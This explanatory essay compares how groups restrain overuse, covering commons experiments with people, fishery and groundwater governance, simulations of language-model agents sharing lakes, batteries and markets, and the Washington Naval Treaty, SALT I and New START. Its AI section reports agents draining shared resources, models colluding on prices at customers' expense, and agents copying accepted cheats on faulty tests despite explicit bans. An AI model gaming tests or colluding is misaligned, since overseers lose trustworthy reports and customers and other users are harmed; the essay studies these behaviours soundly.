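Players could restrain one another by talking, even though nobody could enforce a promise or see who had broken one. They saw only the group's total, so they scolded the unknown culprit. One complaint was that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Such scolding was often enough to curb overinvestment.

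When players could fine one another but not talk, the fines were almost useless because their cost wiped out the gains from better behavior. Players paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else. Some who were fined didn't know who had done it and retaliated against players with low investments, whom they suspected. Groups that chose their own fines did best, but their players had experience, and groups willing to adopt fines may have been more cooperative from the start.

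Later experiments have confirmed the value of talk more consistently than that of fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that informal agreements increased cooperation in a similar game, but fines did not, with or without talk. Players in the original experiments had equal numbers of tokens, so the results are weak evidence about groups in which one member has much better equipment than the rest.

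### Can a group with penalties outcompete one without?

Players in these experiments could not leave their group. Outside the lab, a group that restrains its members may lose them to a freer one, or fill up with newcomers who exploit it. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 by letting players choose between a group with penalties and one without. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives the details.

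The experiment had 84 people in seven populations of 12, who played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose to join a group with penalties or one without, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a joint project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among that group's members. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. In the group with penalties, a player could spend a token to take three from another member, or to give one as a reward. With no punishment, each member earned 52 tokens a round if everyone in the group contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

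At first, only 37% of players chose the group with penalties. They contributed an average of 12.7 tokens, compared with 7.3 in the other group, but spent so much on punishment that they earned about 14% less (38.1 against 44.4). Restrained agents in the two-type model give up only 10%. But from round five, high contributors in the group with penalties earned more than free riders in the other group. By the end, 93% of players had joined the group with penalties, where contributions averaged 19.4 tokens. The few players left in the other group contributed nothing.

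Several conditions made this possible:

- **Contributions stayed within the group.** Free riders in the other group got no share of them. Anyone who moved in to get a share also became subject to penalties, and 80% of those who moved raised their contributions immediately.
- **Cheating was visible and cheap to punish.** In a group of four, a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so. The other three can cancel that gain by spending four tokens, or 1.3 each. In a group of 12, the gain is 17.3 tokens, but the other 11 need to spend only about half a token each.
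- **Some players punished at a loss.** At least 15% of the population both contributed heavily and paid to punish others early on. Most newcomers then copied them. As free riding disappeared, these players' earnings came to within 2% of those of cooperators who never punished.
- **Early losses didn't shrink the group.** Players began with a reserve of 1,000 tokens, saw how both groups were doing, and could move every round.

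The last condition is a major difference from the two-type model, where whoever earns more in early rounds has more to invest later. A fishing town that earned 14% less than its neighbors while it established its rules might lose its boats to them before the rules raised its earnings. The unrestrained group in the experiment also had no way to take anything from the restrained one, whereas rival fishermen can catch the mackerel that others leave in the sea. The group with penalties won by attracting people who wanted higher earnings, so the result applies best where ruthless competitors can gain by joining and must then follow the rules.

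In a later experiment, Gürerk gave one group only rewards, and its contributions fell to low levels over time, while a group with only penalties did as well as the original group. Players mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating. When Gürerk told new players how earlier groups had fared, more of them chose penalties at the start, and they wasted less on punishment. A group that restrains its members can therefore reduce its early losses by showing people that the arrangement has worked elsewhere.

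Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all of their criteria for success in five cities. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended up in the group with penalties, where they earned 42.6 tokens against 41.3 outside it, too small a difference to rule out chance. In Warsaw, 83% joined that group, but their earnings advantage wasn't statistically clear either. The main finding is solid for students in Europe at the punishment costs tested. The researchers left open how expensive punishment could become before the advantage disappeared.

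### Punishing the people who cooperate

Penalties restrain ruthless users only if people impose them on those users. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a similar game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with and without penalties. A penalty again cost the punisher one token and the target three.

In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, but in Muscat and Athens players punished generous members about as harshly as free riders. Players contributed less in cities where punishment of generous members was more common.

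| City | Average contribution without penalties (of 20) | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, penalties had no statistically detectable effect on cooperation. Revenge is one likely reason. Players who had received a penalty in one round punished more cooperators in the next, though they couldn't know who had punished them. People in a fishing village usually know who punished them, so they can take revenge more accurately, but they may also be afraid to punish a powerful neighbor.

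Players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal penalties work best alongside good courts and police, and are a poor substitute for them. The comparison can't prove this because it used one group of students from each city, but it suggests that some groups that seem to govern themselves depend on a state to keep their disputes from turning into feuds.

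Letting people choose their group may also help. Lo Iacono and colleagues cite an experiment in Turkey that supported the main findings of the 2006 study, even though penalties did little to help the fixed groups in Istanbul. Players who can leave don't have to stay with people who punish them for cooperating.

### From one harbor to an ocean

Members of a small group meet repeatedly, recognize a stranger's boat and hear about a cheat within a day. These advantages are hard to keep as a resource gets larger. Ostrom acknowledged that separate local groups handle some things badly, including conflicts with their neighbors, scientific research and resources that cross many boundaries. She favored polycentric systems, in which many local bodies make their own rules and larger ones provide courts, data and limits that no single locality can set.

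In a coastal groundwater basin in California, cities, water companies and oil companies were pumping out so much fresh water that the sea was seeping in. They met monthly in a private association, fought over the cause in court, and then went to the legislature and the voters to create a district that would replenish the basin. The users worked out much of the solution themselves, but they relied on the state for a court and a law.

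Maine gave its lobster fishermen a similar role in 1995. The state divided the coast into zones, each with an elected council, and license holders can vote to limit the number of traps in their zone. The votes are binding, so fishermen can get a limit enforced without cutting anyone's gear. These arrangements show that self-government can extend well beyond a village, though in both cases a state had authority over the users.

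The governments that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic have no such state above them, though they meet some of the other conditions. They are few, they negotiate every year, and an independent scientific body reports their catches. But they can't exclude a government that takes too much, since the fish swim into its waters, and they lack a penalty that it would fear. Their new measure against Russian boats could supply such a penalty, because those boats use other members' help at sea. But Iceland and the Faroe Islands could catch much of their mackerel in their own waters, where no other government could stop them.

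## Do the same rules restrain AI agents that share a resource?

Researchers have begun to run commons experiments with AI agents in place of people. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and then carries it out. Agents run by different owners can draw on the same websites, computing services or power supply. Simulations also let researchers change one rule while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible in a real fishery.

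### Five agents on a lake

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation carries out all five choices at once and reveals them, and then the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch any more fish. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, sheep graze a shared pasture and factories pollute a shared river.

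The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over a 12-month run. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now outdated. Most used up the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Much of the failure came from bad arithmetic. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents how much everyone could take before the stock shrank, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Conversation also helped, as it did in Ostrom's experiments with people. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by about a fifth more than those that could.

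The researchers also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine, then added a fifth with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from 8 to 5, the average catch fell by almost half, and catches became much less equal. The original agents could argue with the newcomer but couldn't fine or expel it. In one run, they persuaded it to take less. A difference of three runs is small, though, and some of the inequality may come from the newcomer's late start.

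### A shared battery with no rules

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used newer language models and did not let them talk to each other. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed one user's electricity. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day. Together the four were short by 11 kWh a night, which they could request from a shared reserve. The reserve refilled by the same equation as the fish stock in the earlier fishery model, fastest when it was half full.

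Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to keep its own power on and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve. Agents couldn't see one another's requests. The experiment had 180 runs of 24 rounds each, with ten runs for each model in each of six conditions. The four main conditions differed only in how fast the reserve refilled.

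| Most the reserve can regain per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% to 0.5% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% to 58% |

Each row gives the range across the three models. At the slowest speed, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They could have kept it half full by each going without roughly half a kilowatt-hour a night, less than 5% of what they needed.

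Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The models behaved more like users who valued each round at about 90%. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but didn't help the other two models. As on Alexander's lake, a binding limit would have left even selfish participants better off.

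### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a way to impose such a limit. Five agents again share a lake for 12 rounds, but each now needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that catches less makes up the difference from its savings and drops out permanently when they run out.

After each harvest, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the lake and shows voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approves, the simulation carries out the law in every later round, so no agent can ignore a fine or refuse to leave.

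Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs per model in each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled someone.

| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Successes without laws | Successes with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
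| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Fatal | Falls to 28 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

On the abundant lake, laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%. That difference would be statistically significant by itself (p = 0.035) but isn't after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). Rehm's measure of overshoot also barely changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from tighter limits on fishing.

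On the fatal lake, the catch eventually feeds only four agents. The group has to expel someone, live off savings or let someone starve. Across the three lakes, agents often proposed to expel a named member, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposals to cap catches. Many of the expulsion laws were also harsher than necessary. Of 118 on the fatal lake, 91 would have removed at least two agents.

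Two changes each raised successes on the fatal lake to 11 of 40. The first gave the agents a treasury of 100 units to start with, which they could share out by law, and all five members remained in ten of those successes. The second let the models reason at length before they proposed and voted, and all 11 of those successes involved removing members. Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone produced six successes, too few to rule out chance.

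Rehm then held 5,760 votes on a law that removed one agent, varying only the details of the situation and a note at the end of the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time when the note emphasized duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when it was an instruction to act in their own interest. An owner may therefore be able to make an agent less restrained by changing one sentence in its prompt.

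### A ban in the prompt

Rehm's simulation enforced every law perfectly and at no cost. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes agents that made rules without such enforcement. They played a game in which each could contribute to a joint project. One group required every member to contribute at least 1% of its wealth and declared that shortfalls would be deducted "automatically." The simulation had no mechanism for deducting them, so the agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to comply.

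These self-governing groups were reluctant to adopt penalties for their own members. Some human groups in Ostrom's experiments also declined to use fines. When an outside optimization program wrote the rules for the AI agents, it set a fine of one token for anyone who contributed fewer than ten.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with an enforced one. In its simulated market, two firms run by language models decide how much of several products to sell. The firms can collude to raise prices by each selling different products. The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rule, with a ban on collusion written into the prompt, and with a public list of violations and penalties. A separate program enforced the list by checking the market's results for signs of collusion and applying the penalties.

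The written ban brought no reliable improvement, but with enforced penalties, severe collusion fell sharply, from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The enforcement program and the researchers' scores both relied on visible market results, so some firms may have colluded in less visible ways.

The firms were holding back for each other's benefit at their customers' expense, which was the reverse of the aim on the lake. Training agents to cooperate with one another could therefore protect a fishery but harm the customers in a market.

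### When users copy the winners

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the choice owners face when a sentence can make their agents more or less restrained. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that put either the group or the individual first, and collected 9,216 strategies for three games. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into code, which allowed the researchers to run large groups cheaply.

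The simulation then assigned each of 512 users a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. In each generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared scores with a randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible group result to 100% for the best.

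| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a joint project | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Exploitative strategies spread when users copied successful ones, especially in large groups. Small groups did better partly because some contained only collective users by chance, which almost never happens in a group of 64. Those groups scored well enough for others to copy them.

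Scoring higher by a tenth of the full scale raised a user's chance of being copied only slightly, from 50% at equal scores to 52.5%. But if selfish users kept that lead, the ratio of selfish to collective users would grow by about 5% a generation, roughly half the rate in the two-type model.

The results depended on how strongly users favored higher scores, though larger groups remained at greater risk. The agents also lacked defenses, since they were anonymous and couldn't talk, impose penalties, or choose their group. In Gürerk's experiment, people also moved toward whatever paid best, but that led them to the group with penalties.

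### Competition, imitation and cheating

Ruthlessness may spread among AI agents even if their owners don't choose it. In the experiment by El and Zou described earlier, most measures of harm rose as two models learned to win an audience's approval. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But fewer measures got worse when El and Zou repeated the training with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography. Five of the ten measures got worse under both training methods, compared with nine for the first audience. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still rose, while false claims in campaign texts didn't change on average.

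El and Zou also ran into an enforced rule when OpenAI's training service rejected their attempt to train one of the company's models on election material. The service had no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

Agents can pick up bad conduct from one another while they work, as well as through training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly.

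Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. An automatic check marked any code in the record that passed the tests as accepted, including cheats, even though the instructions banned cheating. After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

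Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized its author reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations that both fit these results. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and the record also shows them a method that works when every honest attempt has failed.

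Vaid then placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. If honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

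The two-type model assumed that agents never change type, but many of Vaid's agents changed after reading one file. The change didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Not every model changed, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

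Vaid's agents weren't competing for anything, and most experiments began with a cheat the researcher had planted. The study is good evidence that cheating spreads by example. It doesn't measure how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work, or how much a cheat gains at its rivals' expense.

### Who could enforce a rule on real agents

None of these simulations can predict how often real agents will exhaust a shared resource. Most used small, cheap versions of current models, and a change of wording could move the results by tens of percentage points. They also provide little evidence about capture by the strongest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to harvest, whereas real owners differ greatly in money and computing power. The comparison between written and enforced rules is more likely to hold for real agents,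 because it doesn't depend on the exact rates.

Whether anyone can enforce a rule depends on where the agents work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can impose whatever controls it likes. For instance, it could follow Vaid's suggestion and accept only code that passes tests the agents can't see. When several organizations deploy agents under shared rules, each depends on the others to follow those rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

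Rehm's lake resembles the first setting, because one system controlled the fish, the votes and the penalties. The most worrying conditions in the study by Willis and colleagues, with large numbers of anonymous agents and no penalties, are closer to the open internet. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which AI crawlers competing to download training data sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went offline. The crawlers' owners got the data, while the websites and their other users were harmed. A rule for such owners has to control something they need, such as access to the sites or the computing power to use the data.

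## What have limits on weapons done to arms races?

Military rivals, like the governments that fish for mackerel, have no authority above them to enforce a limit. They have still signed limits on their own weapons for more than a century, and have kept to some of those limits for years.

An arms race resembles the race to fish because the sides compete for relative security, so each gains at the other's expense. If two equal states both double their fleets, neither is safer, just as owners who all buy faster boats end up with the same shares of the catch. But security has no stock that scientists can measure and no natural total to cap. Nobody hands out shares either, so the rivals have to agree on how strong each may be.

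A simple model shows what they can gain. Suppose two states compete for something worth 100, and each gets a fraction equal to its share of their combined strength. Battleships cost 1 per unit of strength. With no limit, each state builds 25 units, gets half the prize and comes out 25 ahead. If both stop at 5 units, each still gets half but comes out 45 ahead. (A state that secretly builds 17 while the other stops at 5 comes out 60 ahead, so each has a reason to cheat.)

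Now suppose the treaty covers only battleships, and cruisers provide the same strength at twice the price. Each state builds 5 units of battleships and 7.5 units of cruisers, spending 20 in total. The treaty halves the strength of both fleets but cuts their cost by only a fifth. A stricter limit of 2.5 units saves less, because each state replaces the missing battleships with cruisers at twice the price. Neither state builds any cruisers if they cost at least five times as much as battleships.

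### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned battleships they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building and fix the sizes of their future fleets roughly in proportion to their existing ones, counting unfinished ships. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, gives the final allowances for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3.

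According to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, the limits required the five countries to scrap over 1.6 million tons of capital ships, nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons they could keep in the long run. Many of the scrapped tons were old or unfinished ships. The countries also agreed not to build new capital ships for ten years, except for two that Britain needed to catch up in quality. After that, they could replace ships that were 20 years old with ships of up to 35,000 tons.

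Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific had to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender to win. A 10 to 7 ratio would keep the American fleet below that threshold, at 1.43 times Japan's strength, while 10 to 6 would put it above, at 1.67. But Japan had only 55% of America's capital ships and 18% of its economic output, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, so it would have fallen far behind in an open race. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Japan accepted the ratio, and in return the United States gave up its right to fortify Guam. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for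 60%.

The rivalry soon moved to cruisers. The treaty defined a capital ship as one of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches, and it set no limit on the number of smaller warships. Within a few years, all five navies were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped these at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan then built four cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each, which counted as light cruisers, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties ended. The United States also built light cruisers with fifteen guns.

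Because the limits were set in tons, designers tried to get more out of each ton. They welded hulls instead of riveting them and installed lighter engines. Japan went furthest, putting heavy armament on torpedo boats just under 600 tons because the London treaty exempted most ships below that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, and about 100 of its crew died.

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the 60% ratio, and after 1930 they gained control of the navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the next conference it demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and walked out when they refused. In 1936, the remaining powers agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, with a clause that raised the limit to 16 if any of the Washington signatories refused to join. Japan refused, and built the *Yamato*, a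 battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

Leaving the treaty did Japan little good, because the United States could now use its full industrial advantage. By late 1941, Japan had about 70% of American naval strength, the ratio its planners had always wanted. But they expected it to fall to about 30% by 1944, which gave them a reason to attack early.

### SALT I and multiple warheads

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty on missile defense and a five-year Interim Agreement on missiles. The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from building more land-based silos, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.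 It also capped submarine launch tubes, of which the United States had 656 and the Soviet Union 740, though each could add some by retiring older missiles.

Launchers were convenient to limit because satellites could count silos and submarines. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Engineers had recently found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, projected that this would increase the warheads on land-based missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 with no new silos. The increase at sea was larger because the new Poseidon submarine missile carried about ten warheads.

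| US missiles | Launchers | Targets they could hit with one warhead each | Targets by the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,054 | About 2,150 |
| On submarines | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | About 7,300 |

The land-based total includes 550 missiles with three warheads each, and the submarine total includes 496 Poseidons. A few years later, the Soviet Union began deploying multiple warheads on larger missiles. By the mid-1980s, 818 of its land-based missiles carried about 5,800 warheads between them.

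Multiple warheads also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo, so two have a 91% chance. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker fires two missiles at each silo and so uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each carries ten, one missile can attack five silos and destroy between four and five of them on average.

The United States started deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, two years before it signed the Interim Agreement, so the timing doesn't fit the common claim that the agreement pushed the arms race in a worse direction. According to the briefing notes, the United States also had no plans for more land-based launchers, so the freeze gave it no new reason to add warheads, though the freeze may have given the Soviet Union one. The fairer criticism is that the negotiators failed to ban the most dangerous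 new weapon when they had the chance. Henry Kissinger, who led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

### New START

The United States and Russia had found a way to count warheads by the time they signed New START in 2010. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) describes the treaty as the eighth agreement since 1972 to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and the last to remain in force. Its three limits took effect in February 2018, and the Arms Control Association reported what each side declared that month.

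| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 652 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 779 |

The 1991 START I treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a missile carried. Its last data exchange listed over 5,900 American warheads when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Under New START, each side declared how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors could arrive at a base on short notice, pick one missile and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.

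Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). By early 2021, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications about movements and other changes (Federation of American Scientists, *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*). Their combined deployed warheads fell 16%, from 3,337 in 2011 to 2,794 in 2018. The United States ended up 200 warheads below its warhead limit and exactly at its launcher limit, so the warhead limit probably changed its plans less.

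Inspections stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it suspended the treaty and stopped sending data, but promised to keep to the limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

New START's limits seem to have held for a while without inspections. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia hadn't gone far over them in 2024, though it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Using satellites and other intelligence, American officials could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

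In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States didn't take up the offer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

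The United States and Russia both have many warheads in storage and missiles with room for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could eventually add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. It could also add at most 800 to 900 to its submarines, though 400 to 500 is more realistic. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Each country could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but loading submarines would take many months and land-based missiles even longer. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the federation considers that highly unlikely.

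Congress has set aside $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The treaty's expiry also ended the official declarations that researchers had relied on (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*), so outsiders will find it harder to tell what either country does next.

### Does the competition always move?

The naval treaties are the clearest case of competition moving from a limited weapon to one the treaties did not limit. Navies built cruisers to the limits of the treaty definition and changed the designs when those limits changed. Nobody could foresee which substitute would matter most. The Washington treaty let the United States and Japan convert some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. One of these, the *Akagi*, was the flagship of the force that attacked Pearl Harbor.

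The other half of SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, is a counterexample. It limited each side to two missile defense sites, later reduced to one. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, and the United States shut its only site in 1976. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar in Siberia, but later admitted this and took the radar down. Neither side built a nationwide defense in the 30 years before the United States withdrew in June 2002. The limit also weakened one of the main arguments for multiple warheads, that a missile needed them to get through the other side's defenses.

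Since 2002, Russia has developed new ways around American defenses, including the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that it says flew 14,000 kilometers in an October 2025 test. Putin has presented such weapons as an answer to missile defense. On that account, the end of the ABM Treaty, which had limited missile defenses, did more to start this competition than New START did. The Burevestnik could also look like a substitute for the missiles New START limited, since that treaty didn't cover ground-launched cruise missiles.

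New START also made the competition safer in some ways. Under SALT I, a country could add warheads to a missile without using up any of its allowance, but under New START each added warhead counted toward the limit. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles now carry a single warhead, though about half could carry three. The treaty didn't limit warheads in storage, so both sides kept large reserves. Those reserves would let the two arsenals nearly double now, but a warhead in a depot can't be launched in a few minutes.

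The treaty was also lenient toward bombers, counting each as one warhead even though it can carry 16 to 20. This loophole matters less than it would for missiles, because bombers take hours to reach their targets, their crews can turn back, and neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on board. Russia could also have turned to short-range nuclear weapons, since no treaty limited how many it could have. Kristensen and Korda report that US officials have so far seen no sign of a large increase in Russia's stockpile of these weapons.

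SALT I didn't cover missiles on mobile launchers. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to count, but the Soviet Union refused, according to a treaty history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Mobile missiles are also hard to destroy, so a country that has them is under less pressure to fire first in a crisis. Negotiators have to weigh that advantage against the difficulty of counting the missiles accurately.

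### What the limits were worth

Historians disagree about whether the Washington treaty was a good bargain. Corelli Barnett, in *The Collapse of British Power*, argued that it left Britain's shipyards with too little work to keep the capacity they needed for rearmament in the 1930s, and that Britain gave up its alliance with Japan for American goodwill. Other historians reply that Britain couldn't have afforded a race with the United States. The treaty spared all three countries the expense of the battleships they had planned for the 1920s, and they spent only part of the savings on cruisers. The long pause in building did weaken Britain's shipyards, but Britain would probably have been worse off facing an unlimited American fleet.

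A similar dispute concerns what the Americans wanted from SALT I. The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that some of President Richard Nixon's advisers saw the agreement as a way to compete. It would stop the Soviet Union from adding launchers, where it was gaining, while the United States pressed ahead in technology, where it led. The briefing notes support this reading by describing the freeze as a way to keep the Soviet lead in launchers from growing large enough to threaten the American lead in weapons. If Maurer is right, the lack of a limit on warheads was part of the deal's appeal in Washington.

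In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of checking compliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Every later treaty relied on this commitment. A state that can count its rival's missiles doesn't have to build for the worst case. Russia and the United States planned their current modernization programs on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

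By 2026, much of that benefit was gone. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends the decision to let New START lapse on the grounds that Russia had violated it for years and that it left China free to expand. The argument about violations is strong on inspections and data, which Russia had cut off entirely, but weaker on the number of weapons, where the State Department found at most a small excess. Putin's offer didn't include verification either, but the United States would have given up little by accepting it, since either country could have started loading warheads if the other did.

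### Shares that a rival won't accept

Arms negotiators have mostly based each side's share on what it already had. This is the easiest basis for an agreement because no country has to give up its rank. Alaska's halibut council did much the same when it based quotas on past landings. But this method also makes the existing order permanent, and a country with a small share may accept that only while it is weak.

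One way to judge whether a country should stay in the treaty is to compare its share under the treaty with the share it would expect in an open race, minus the cost of racing. Japan's treaty share was much better than it could have won in a building race with the United States, so by this measure it should have stayed. The historian Sadao Asada explains its exit mainly by a struggle within the Japanese navy, in which officers who considered the ratio humiliating and militarily fatal defeated those who shared Katō's view. A published ratio is easy to oppose in this way because politicians can immediately see that their country is allowed fewer ships, while the benefits of a smaller American fleet have to be explained.

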